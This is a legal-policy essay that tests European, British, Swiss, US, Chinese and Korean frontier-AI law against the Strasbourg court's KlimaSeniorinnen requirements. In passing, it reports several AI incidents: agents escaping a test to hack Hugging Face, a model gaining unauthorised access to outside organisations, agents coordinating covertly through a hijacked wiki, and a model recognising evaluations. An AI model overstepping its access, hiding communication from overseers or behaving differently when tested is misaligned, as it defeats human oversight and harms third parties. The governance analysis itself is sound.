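The race argument can be right. If the rival's risk is 12%, a rule that halves the danger from the home developer still raises the total risk. But it takes a rival four times as dangerous as the home developer was before the rule. If the rival is no more dangerous than the home developer was before the rule, the rule reduces the total risk, however much it lowers the home developer's chance of leading. The risk is at most the original 2% if the lead passes to the rival, and it falls to 1% if the home developer keeps it.

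The break-even point depends heavily on how much the rule slows the developer. If the developer's chance of leading fell only to 65%, the rule would do harm only if the rival's risk exceeded 15%, but if it fell to 50%, any rival risk above 4.5% would be enough. If the rival's risk were 10%, a court that could not tell which case was closer to the truth would not know whether the rule would help or do harm.

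A small country cannot dismiss the problem just because its developer is unlikely to win. If the developer's chance of leading fell from 7% to 6%, the break-even point would still be 8%, although much less would be at stake either way. A country with no frontier developer has no such chance to lose, so most members of the Council of Europe could not use this version of the argument.

If a European state has an AI developer, that developer's main competitors are American companies, sometimes with the same owner. If a British rule slowed Google DeepMind's work in London, Google might move some of it to California. That would weaken the rule, but the British government would struggle to argue that the same company is four times as dangerous in California as in London.

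The example makes two assumptions that favour the race argument: that only the leader is dangerous, and that the rival's behaviour never changes. But criminals can misuse a model that is in third place, and for such dangers the rule removes about one percentage point of risk regardless of who leads. The rival's behaviour could also change. If the 12% rival copied part of the rule and its risk fell to 10%, the total would be 4.6%, lower than the 5.0% the world faced without any rule. However, a rival could also respond to its improved position by taking more risks.

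To use this calculation, a court would need the home developer's risk with and without the rule, its chance of leading in each case, and the rival's risk. Nobody can measure any of these well. The rival's risk is probably the hardest to estimate, because outsiders see little of what happens inside a foreign laboratory, and what a government does know may come from spies.

### Do competitors really refuse to slow down?

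A government is entitled to point out that voluntary restraint has a poor record. Druzin and colleagues note that industry leaders called for a six-month pause in March 2023, and nobody paused. They think competition has become fiercer since Chinese companies released the DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-Max models.

That record is a better argument for common rules than for having none. OpenAI has proposed a limit, and Anthropic has offered to collaborate, although it criticised perplexity as the measure. This makes it hard to insist that no competitor will ever accept a limit. But so far the companies have only made statements, and an agreement between American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

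China's position is more mixed than people who cite the AI race usually allow. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in March 2024 a group of leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and called for "decisive action" to avoid catastrophe, as Druzin and colleagues note. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation, with safety standards for every stage of a system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. In the same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that the most capable models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival.

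These statements make it harder to assume that a Chinese developer would be many times as dangerous as a Western one, although an essay does not slow AI development and China could enforce strict standards loosely when they got in the way. The statements also suggest that other countries may be willing to copy a rule once one country adopts it, and in the example above, a fairly small improvement in the rival was enough to reverse the result.

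Some safety measures also barely slow a developer down. It can report serious incidents to a regulator, let employees raise concerns and share the results of tests it already runs while training continues. Better protection against theft even helps a company keep its lead, because a rival could otherwise catch up by stealing its model. If a measure reduced the home developer's risk only from 2% to 1.8%, and its chance of leading only from 70% to 69%, the rival's risk would have to be almost 16% before the measure did harm. The race argument is strong only against slow and expensive rules, such as a long pause or a licence for every training run.

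### How might the Court handle the argument?

The claims about a small share and a less careful rival raise different legal questions. A government that relies on its small share accepts that a measure would help but denies that it has to take part. The Court answers that argument directly in paragraph 442. A government that fears a less careful rival argues that the measure would endanger the people it is meant to protect. If that is true, the measure is not "reasonable" in the sense of paragraph 444, and the Court could hardly require it.

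Both sides can appeal to precaution, so it does not settle the matter. One side fears an accident at home, the other fears a more reckless developer abroad, and neither can prove its case. The Court would probably treat the choice as one about means, where it gives states a wide margin of appreciation.

Even with a wide margin of appreciation, the government would still have to give evidence. In *Jugheli and Others v. Georgia* (2017), a case about air pollution from a power plant, the Strasbourg judges held that the onus is on the state to justify, "using detailed and rigorous data", why some people must bear a heavy burden for everyone else's benefit. The Dutch Supreme Court quotes this case in *Urgenda*. The *KlimaSeniorinnen* judges also reiterated that sometimes only the government has the information that could confirm or refute a complaint (paragraph 427). Both points fit a race defence,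 in which officials ask residents to accept a danger at home because of what the officials believe about laboratories abroad.

A government could be asked to identify the rival, estimate how much delay the rule would cause, and explain why it could not reduce that delay by acting with other states, though it would be unrealistic to expect exact probabilities. It could publish this analysis in an assessment with the secret parts removed. National courts have enforced duties of assessment even when a valuable industry was at stake. *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back* (Green, 2026) reports that Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the production approvals for three oilfields on 13 November 2026 in a case about environmental assessments.

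The government would also have to defend its inaction separately for each measure. Fear of losing the lead might justify refusing to pause development for a year, but it could not explain why the government had never asked its developers how they protect their models from theft.

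## Does European Union AI law meet the Court's requirements?

Member states of the European Union can answer a charge of inaction better than most states, because the EU has a general law on AI with special rules for the most capable models. If the Court applied an AI version of its five requirements, those rules would meet the one on updating well and the one on evidence fairly well. They would fail the one on quantification, because they set no limit on acceptable risk. Anyone who took this complaint to Strasbourg would have to bring it against a member state, since the EU has not joined the Convention, and the state could often reply that EU law had left it no choice.

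### The requirements, rewritten for AI

This table adapts the five requirements in paragraph 550 of *KlimaSeniorinnen* to frontier AI. The last row adds the procedural safeguards that the Court lists in paragraph 554. The AI versions are analogies, and the assessments concern EU law as it stood in early December 2026.

| Climate requirement | Version for AI | Does EU law meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Date for neutrality, with quantified emissions until then | A quantified goal for catastrophic AI risk, with a timeline | No |
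| (b) Intermediate targets and pathways | Interim limits that lead to the goal | No |
| (c) Evidence of compliance | Evidence that developers and the state are keeping within the limits | Partly |
| (d) Targets kept up to date | Regular revision on the best available evidence | Mostly |
| (e) Timely and consistent action | Rules that apply before the danger arises, and steady enforcement | Partly |
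| Procedural safeguards | Public access to information about the risk, and a say in the rules | Partly |

### How does the EU regulate the most capable models?

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Much of the Act concerns systems with a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications, but it has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest of these rules, in *Article 55*, apply only to models with "systemic risk". This is a risk that is specific to the most powerful models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

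The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and can try to show that the model does not have systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of these models must test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", which includes deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The systemic risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). EU law therefore already covers both main kinds of catastrophic AI risk, misuse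 and loss of control.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code that summer, but Meta refused. The EU AI Act requires a company that does not follow the code to show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

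The safety chapter tells each company to write a framework for managing risk. For each main risk, the company defines tiers based on measurable capabilities, decides which tiers are acceptable, and explains why. The company promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises all this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market.

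The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets examiners demand a model's source code and weights, the numbers that training produces. They can ask for every level of access the company gives its own staff, and can require it to switch off logs of what they do. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm and preliminary signs of an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

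### Does anyone set a limit on the risk?

The only prominent number in these rules, the computing threshold of 10²⁵, determines which models they cover. It does not limit what anyone may build. Any number of companies could each use a hundred times as much computing power if they carried out the required tests and precautions. The duty to "mitigate" systemic risk does not specify how much risk may remain.

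In practice, each developer first decides what level of risk is unacceptable. One company might treat a model as unacceptable if it doubled novices' success rate in a simulated biological attack, and another only if it raised the rate fivefold. Both could satisfy the code if the AI Office accepted their reasons. EU residents could not look up a single limit that is supposed to protect them, because each company would have its own.

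Under Article 93 of the Act, if an evaluation gives the Commission serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, it can require further precautions or restrict the model, whatever the company's own framework allows. The Commission can also reject a framework as inadequate, so the EU does not leave the matter entirely to developers. But without a published standard, the Commission would have to argue each case individually.

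That is not enough for requirement (a). Companies' tiers are measurable, but nobody can add them up or compare them with an EU-wide goal. The Act also does not require any public body to estimate the total risk from all the models on the market. The EU does set EU-wide goals where the science supports them. Its climate law requires net zero emissions by 2050 and a cut of at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030.

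The EU's lawyers could answer that nobody can yet calculate a safe amount of AI risk, and that requiring measurable tiers is at least an attempt at quantification, which Switzerland never made. A sympathetic court might accept this argument for now, but it would be harder to accept if the AI Office collected several years of companies' tiers and test results and still set no common minimum.

The EU also fails requirement (b), because it has set no goal for interim targets to lead to. The Act's timetable sets when duties begin, but it does not require the risk to fall by any date.

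The code requires companies to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to explain their assumptions. These forecasts could be very useful to a regulator because they would show roughly how long it had to prepare. They look a little like a climate pathway, but a pathway sets out how fast a state will reduce emissions, and these forecasts only estimate how fast the danger may grow. A government that published only a forecast of rising emissions would not satisfy the Court.

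### Could the EU show that its rules are working?

For requirement (c), the EU could show only that developers had followed the prescribed steps. It could gather a great deal of evidence of this, and its right to examine model weights lets it learn much more than a state could from published safety reports.

It is less certain whether the AI Office can use its powers well. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that few of its employees work on AI safety. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. In a November open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and other groups said that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked for more capacity to check claims about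 computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Incidents from 2026 support that request. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki, used it to pass messages to one another for two months, and wrote about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered this and that OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission. A duty to report incidents cannot help if the company has not noticed them.

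The code also gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. As The Next Web points out, it sets no obvious deadline for reporting that a model behaved in unintended ways without causing measurable harm. Such near misses may be a regulator's most useful evidence about loss of control, because the regulator cannot wait for a catastrophe to learn whether its rules work.

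EU law therefore only partly meets requirement (c). The legal powers are strong, but the EU still depends heavily on what companies notice and choose to disclose, and it has no overall target to judge the evidence against.

### Can the rules keep up with the technology?

The EU does best on requirement (d). The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object. Anthropic now recommends the same 10²⁵ threshold, which suggests the EU chose a more durable figure than regulators who preferred 10²⁶. But as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may fall below the EU's threshold too.

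The power to designate smaller models partly solves this problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a panel of 60 independent experts can vote by simple majority to alert the Commission to a dangerous model. An alert can lead to an evaluation or designation. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. That is a quicker response to new evidence than most climate laws provide for.

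Companies that follow the code must also review their frameworks at least once a year, but a revision need not make a framework stricter. A company whose next model is about to exceed its limit could raise the limit and give the AI Office its reasons. Competition can be one of those reasons, as Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in February 2026 showed. The Court expects updates to follow "the best available evidence", so the AI Office would have to determine whether a company changed its limit because of new safety evidence or a new commercial problem.

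### Has the EU acted in good time?

The Swiss Climate Act set long-term goals but left the government to propose concrete measures to parliament "in good time" (paragraph 565). Given the urgency of climate change, the *KlimaSeniorinnen* judges had difficulty accepting that this commitment was enough to protect people (paragraph 567).

The AI Act contains concrete duties, a regulator and penalties, but no goal that would show whether they are enough. This is nearly the opposite of Switzerland's problem, so the EU does much better than Switzerland did on the specific fault in paragraphs 565 to 567.

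EU AI law has still been slow in places. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until a year later (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU also delayed part of the Act in 2026 through an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems in products that other EU laws regulate. Under the original proposal, the rules would have applied once technical standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. That would have been closer to the Swiss "in good time" wording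 than the fixed dates the EU adopted.

The delay has little effect on frontier models, because the rules for general-purpose models kept their dates. It is still relevant to catastrophic risk, because the high-risk category includes AI that helps run power and water supplies. A court could ask why a government that regards attacks on such systems as a serious danger agreed to the delay.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and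 what the companies had changed since. It had not announced any fines or orders to withdraw a model.

Some politicians think this is too little, including Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, who said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Four months is short for an investigation of this kind, and a court would be unlikely to call it a failure yet, but it might if serious incidents continued and the Commission was still only asking questions in 2028.

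### What about models that nobody has released?

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it may leave that stage unregulated, much as Switzerland's law left a period of years unregulated. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that models at this stage fall outside both the definition of a general-purpose model and the scope of the Act.

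The incidents of summer 2026 made this a practical question. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased one it had built for internal research. In other tests, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the Office judged insufficient, and that some lawyers think the exemption puts testing out of the Office's reach.

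The exemption may be narrower than those lawyers think. Recital 114 of the EU AI Act calls for developers to evaluate models before first placing them on the market, and Article 55 refers to risks that stem from development. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has broken into another company's computers is no longer confined to a laboratory, even if its developer meant it to be. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report similar incidents in future.

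If the broad reading of the exemption is right, the exemption is probably the most serious gap in the Act. A company could keep its most dangerous model for its own use, perhaps to speed up AI research, and EU duties might begin only if it decided to sell the model. This would also be a weakness under the ordinary rules on dangerous activities, which require a state to regulate how an activity is set up, operated and secured. A state that regulated a chemical plant only from the day its products went on sale would hardly meet that requirement.

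### What can the public find out?

EU law does reasonably well on public participation, one of the safeguards in paragraph 554. Companies, researchers and civil society groups commented on drafts of the code, and an advisory forum that includes non-commercial members meets regularly. Anyone can report suspected violations to the AI Office, although its public complaint tool covers AI systems, such as chatbots, and not the underlying models themselves. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, and people who work with developers can use a confidential whistleblower channel.

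The law is weaker on access to information. The Commission must protect trade secrets in the documents it obtains, although it can publish them if there is an overriding interest. The code asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and safety reports only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI's report about the German wiki had arrived but would not say when, so outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI had met the legal deadline.

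Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how a model helps make a pathogen could be dangerous. That is not a reason to keep the date of a report from the public. The Commission could satisfy much of paragraph 554 by publishing the conclusions of its evaluations without the methods.

### Would these gaps amount to a violation?

The Court assesses the requirements as a whole, so failing two of them would not by itself establish a violation. An applicant could object to the lack of quantification and interim targets, as in the Swiss case, but not to a missed target, because the EU has never set one.

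The AI Act would probably fail if the judges insisted on quantification as firmly as they did in paragraphs 570 to 572. They seem more likely to give states more freedom over AI goals while no agreed goal exists, and the Act would then probably pass, with its treatment of unreleased models as its weakest point. But the Court could not rule against the Act itself or the Commission that enforces it.

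### Who would answer in Strasbourg?

The EU's treaties have required it to join the Convention since 2009. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a draft accession agreement, partly because it was concerned that the agreement could undermine the autonomy of EU law. Negotiators provisionally agreed on a new draft in 2023, but the EU has not yet joined.

All 27 EU member states have joined the Convention, and they cannot escape their duties under it by handing powers to the EU. The European Court of Human Rights established this in *Matthews v. United Kingdom* (1999), a case brought by a resident of Gibraltar who could not vote in European elections. However, the Court reviews a state less strictly when it does no more than EU law requires. In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), Ireland had seized an aircraft that a Turkish company had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline, because an EU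 regulation implementing UN sanctions required it to. The Court reasoned that the EU protects fundamental rights about as well as the Convention does, so it presumes that a state in this position respects the Convention.

The presumption applies only if the state had no discretion and the EU's own system of judicial review was available to its full extent, though the Court applies the second condition flexibly. An applicant can still rebut the presumption, though with difficulty, by showing that the protection of their rights was "manifestly deficient". In *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France* (2021), the Court found a violation because France had surrendered a man to Romania under an EU arrest warrant despite solid evidence about the prison conditions he would face.

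Suppose a French resident complains that France has not limited the risk from Mistral's models. France could reply that the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and that the Act is meant to stop member states from adding their own restrictions on AI unless it allows them. A state would find this defence much harder on climate change, because the EU treaties expressly allow member states to adopt stricter environmental rules. The Dutch courts in *Urgenda* could therefore demand more than EU law did. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to create a single market, which leaves member states less room to adopt stricter rules.

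But the applicant would have a good answer, because the presumption applies only when EU law leaves a state no choice. In *Bosphorus*, EU law required Ireland to seize the aircraft. A complaint about weak AI rules concerns something France has failed to do, so France would have to show that EU law prevented it from doing more. The presumption did not apply to Belgium in *M.S.S.*, the case about the Afghan asylum seeker, because EU rules had allowed Belgium to examine his claim itself instead of sending him to Greece.

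The research exemption could then work against France. If the Act does not regulate unreleased models, France will find it harder to argue that the Act prevents it from regulating them. Lawyers could still dispute this, because the Act's first recital refers to preventing national restrictions on the "development" of AI as well as its sale. The Act also leaves national security to member states and does not stop them from preparing hospitals for an engineered outbreak or protecting their computer networks.

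A complaint only about the Commission's conduct, such as a failure to fine OpenAI, might fail for a different reason. In *Connolly v. 15 Member States* (2008), a former Commission official complained about his dismissal. The Court rejected the case because the states themselves had done nothing for which it could hold them responsible. The residents might then have no court that would hear them. The EU's Court of Justice normally hears a challenge to general EU legislation only from someone the legislation affects individually. In *Carvalho* (2021), it rejected a case brought by families who wanted stricter EU climate targets, on the ground that climate change affects everyone. Residents worried about an AI catastrophe would face the same obstacle, since it too would affect everyone.

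The Act also gives member states their own tasks, and the presumption would not protect a state that neglected them. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for supervising AI, although the deadline was August 2025 (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). These authorities mostly supervise AI systems rather than frontier models, so the delay would not prove that a state had ignored catastrophic risk. But a government that had not appointed a regulator could not claim that it was only following EU law.

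## How do the AI laws of other states compare?

The Convention binds the United Kingdom and Switzerland, but neither belongs to the European Union, so neither can answer a complaint by citing EU law. In early December 2026, neither had a statute that limits catastrophic AI risk or requires frontier developers to manage it. This makes them vulnerable to a complaint, because the gaps in Switzerland's rules counted most against it in *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

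California, New York, China and South Korea have gone further in some respects, and three proposals in the US Congress would go further still. The Convention binds none of these governments, but their laws could serve as evidence before the Strasbourg court. Under the real-prospect test, a court must decide which measures a state could reasonably have taken, and a government will struggle to call a measure unworkable if another government already uses it.

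### Does Britain regulate frontier AI?

Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and study their dangers. The institute is a world leader in this work, but it is not a regulator. Developers cooperate voluntarily, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or hearing about an incident. If it thinks a model is unsafe, it cannot make the company do anything about it.

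Other British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Existing laws on data protection, equality and consumer safety apply mainly once a system is in use, so most of the responsibility falls on the user rather than the designer.

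The business committee lists ten gaps, and several closely match the Court's requirements. Britain has not defined acceptable harms or set risk thresholds, so it fails requirements (a) and (b). It does not make developers submit to independent checks, prove that a model is safe before release or report incidents, so it can show little compliance with requirement (c). It also has no controls on training or internal use and no power to halt a deployment. These last gaps would count against Britain even under the ordinary rules on dangerous activities, which do not involve targets.

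Britain does better on knowledge and openness. Few governments have better evidence about frontier models. Under requirement (d), states must use such evidence when they update their targets, but Britain has no targets. The human rights committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings before it published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), so the public has had some say.

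### What has the British government said about the danger?

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" as AI advanced towards systems that could build themselves (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He had asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter briefing him on the risks. In the letter, quoted in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), the institute told him that there are no known methods for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. It remained "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it.

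The letter would help anyone suing the United Kingdom. The *KlimaSeniorinnen* judges had to establish that states knew of the danger of climate change, and in this letter the government's own experts acknowledge the danger of AI. Uncertainty, which a government lawyer would stress, is a weak excuse for having no rules, because the Court does not expect states to wait for certainty before acting.

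The institute's work also shows why testing alone may not be enough. When the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model identified 85% of runs as possible tests, which may have improved its behavior.

The latest budget put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Like adaptation to climate change, much of this spending could limit the damage from an attack, but it does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

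### Why has Britain not legislated?

Burnham wants an international agreement first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he hopes the G20 countries will agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027, and that the government has no timetable for an AI bill. He conceded that governments might have to introduce safeguards before then.

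This plan would be a poor defence in Strasbourg, because the *KlimaSeniorinnen* judges expected binding national rules even from states that had already joined the Paris Agreement, and nobody has yet signed the Manchester Compact. The Compact may also be hard to secure. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

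The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a different reason on 6 December, just after the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service had called for independent researchers to examine advanced models before their commercial release. According to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026), Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests because Britain could lose access to technology from abroad. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that this was "not something any one country could pass a law for".

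That remark is close to the drop-in-the-ocean argument, which the Court has rejected. The worry about access has no real equivalent in climate law, because a country that cuts its emissions does not risk losing something it needs to protect itself. If foreign companies withheld their best models, British hospitals and banks might have more trouble fixing the software flaws that attackers were using those same models to find.

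The evidence for such a loss is thin, however. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no frontier AI statute, and the rate in the EU, which has one, was only four percentage points higher. The comparison makes a complete loss of access look unlikely, but it cannot show what a strict British law would do, particularly since the European Commission could not enforce its own frontier rules until August 2026.

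Reynolds's argument also does not cover Google DeepMind. Britain could require its London laboratories to report accidents and protect their models from theft without affecting what American companies sell to British customers.

British courts could not order the government to bring forward an AI bill. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on Convention rights in British courts, but under section 6 a failure to introduce legislation is not an unlawful act. Residents who object to the lack of a law might therefore have few British remedies to try before going to the Strasbourg court, though they would still have to meet its strict conditions for bringing a case.

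### Would the British cyber bill fill the gap?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to an AI safety law before the UK Parliament. The bill, which was not yet law at the start of December, would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October, the Cabinet Office promised in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to explore also using the bill against loss of control over AI, and to look at how companies could report near misses. The AI minister said the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

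The government then proposed an AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith, who opposes the amendment, thinks it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. Smith also thinks a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used the developer's model.

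If Smith is right, Britain would gain some of the powers that the EU's AI Office already has. But a power to make rules later does not itself set any limits, and the judges had the same doubt about the Swiss Climate Act. The bill also addresses the danger through cybersecurity, so it would cover a hacking agent much better than a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Burnham himself accepts that it does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

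### Does Switzerland have any rules?

Switzerland has no law aimed at catastrophic AI risk. In February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI treaty and adapt Swiss law to it. The Council prefers rules for particular sectors, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, and chose not to copy the EU's AI Act. It told the justice ministry to draft a law on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision for public consultation by the end of 2026, and asked for a separate plan for non-binding measures.

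Binding rules will take much longer. After a consultation, the government revises its draft and sends it to parliament. Voters can then demand a referendum on the law parliament passes, as they did with the climate law they rejected in 2021.

The draft's subject matter is a bigger problem than its timing. Rules on transparency and discrimination could help someone whose job application an algorithm had rejected unfairly, but they would do little about a model that escaped its developer's control. The treaty does require its parties to assess and reduce risks to human rights, so the Swiss could also use it to address catastrophes, but nothing in the Federal Council's instructions suggests that they will.

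Some existing Swiss law is relevant. Since April 2025, for example, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report cyberattacks within 24 hours. The rule would help the authorities respond to an AI-assisted attack on a hospital or power grid, but it puts no duty on the company that built the model.

Switzerland's best defence is that it has no frontier developer to license. A court might accept that as a reason for having no licensing system, but it would be less likely to excuse Switzerland for setting no conditions on the foreign models that Swiss hospitals use, or for never asking the AI laboratories in Zurich how they secure their research.

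### What do California and New York require?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

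SB 53 counts a danger as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This is only half of what requirement (a) would need, because a ceiling on risk has to set both how bad a disaster must be to count and how likely it may be. SB 53 leaves each company to decide the acceptable likelihood.

The law is stronger than the EU's on unreleased models. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which the EU's research exemption may leave uncovered. But SB 53 does not let California block a model. The state's attorney general can only seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue.

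New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited companies from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have put a limit, though not a numerical one, in the law instead of leaving it to each company's own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, and the amended Act no longer included the prohibition.

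The amended Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California's usual deadline. A new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise them.

### What would the bills in Congress add?

The United States has no federal statute like these. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

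The laws differ most in what they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its closest match is requirement (c), on evidence. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would fit requirement (e) well, because the state would act before the public was exposed. Officials would still need a standard for approving models.

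The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, contains the provision closest to an interim target. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Such a limit resembles a rule that emissions may rise by no more than 5% a year, whereas climate law requires emissions to fall over time. It would give governments and researchers time, which is very useful when safety methods lag behind, but it would not by itself reduce the danger to any particular level. The government would also need a good measure of capability, and the leading companies already disagree about which one to use.

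The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Trump could veto any of the three bills, and their prospects are doubtful because he has dismissed guardrails.

### How do China and South Korea compare?

China already has something close to approval before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In practice, these rules cover the main chatbots.

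Under a Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025, developers test a service on a sample of risky questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. In form, this is closer to a quantified limit than anything in European AI law. But the standard mostly concerns political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at hacking. China's 2023 rules also exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, much as the EU's Act excludes research.

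In November 2026, China's planning agency promised legislation and safety standards that could cover training and internal use. Until a draft law appears, nobody can tell whether those standards would limit catastrophic risk or mainly extend China's controls on content.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. These duties partly meet requirement (c). The government sets the computing threshold by decree and can update it without a new law, which helps with requirement (d).

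Like Britain, South Korea depends heavily on foreign models, so it is a better comparison than California. Its law requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative, which shows that an importing country can impose duties on companies based elsewhere. But it is a weak test of Reynolds's fear, because few companies would leave a large market to avoid such small penalties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

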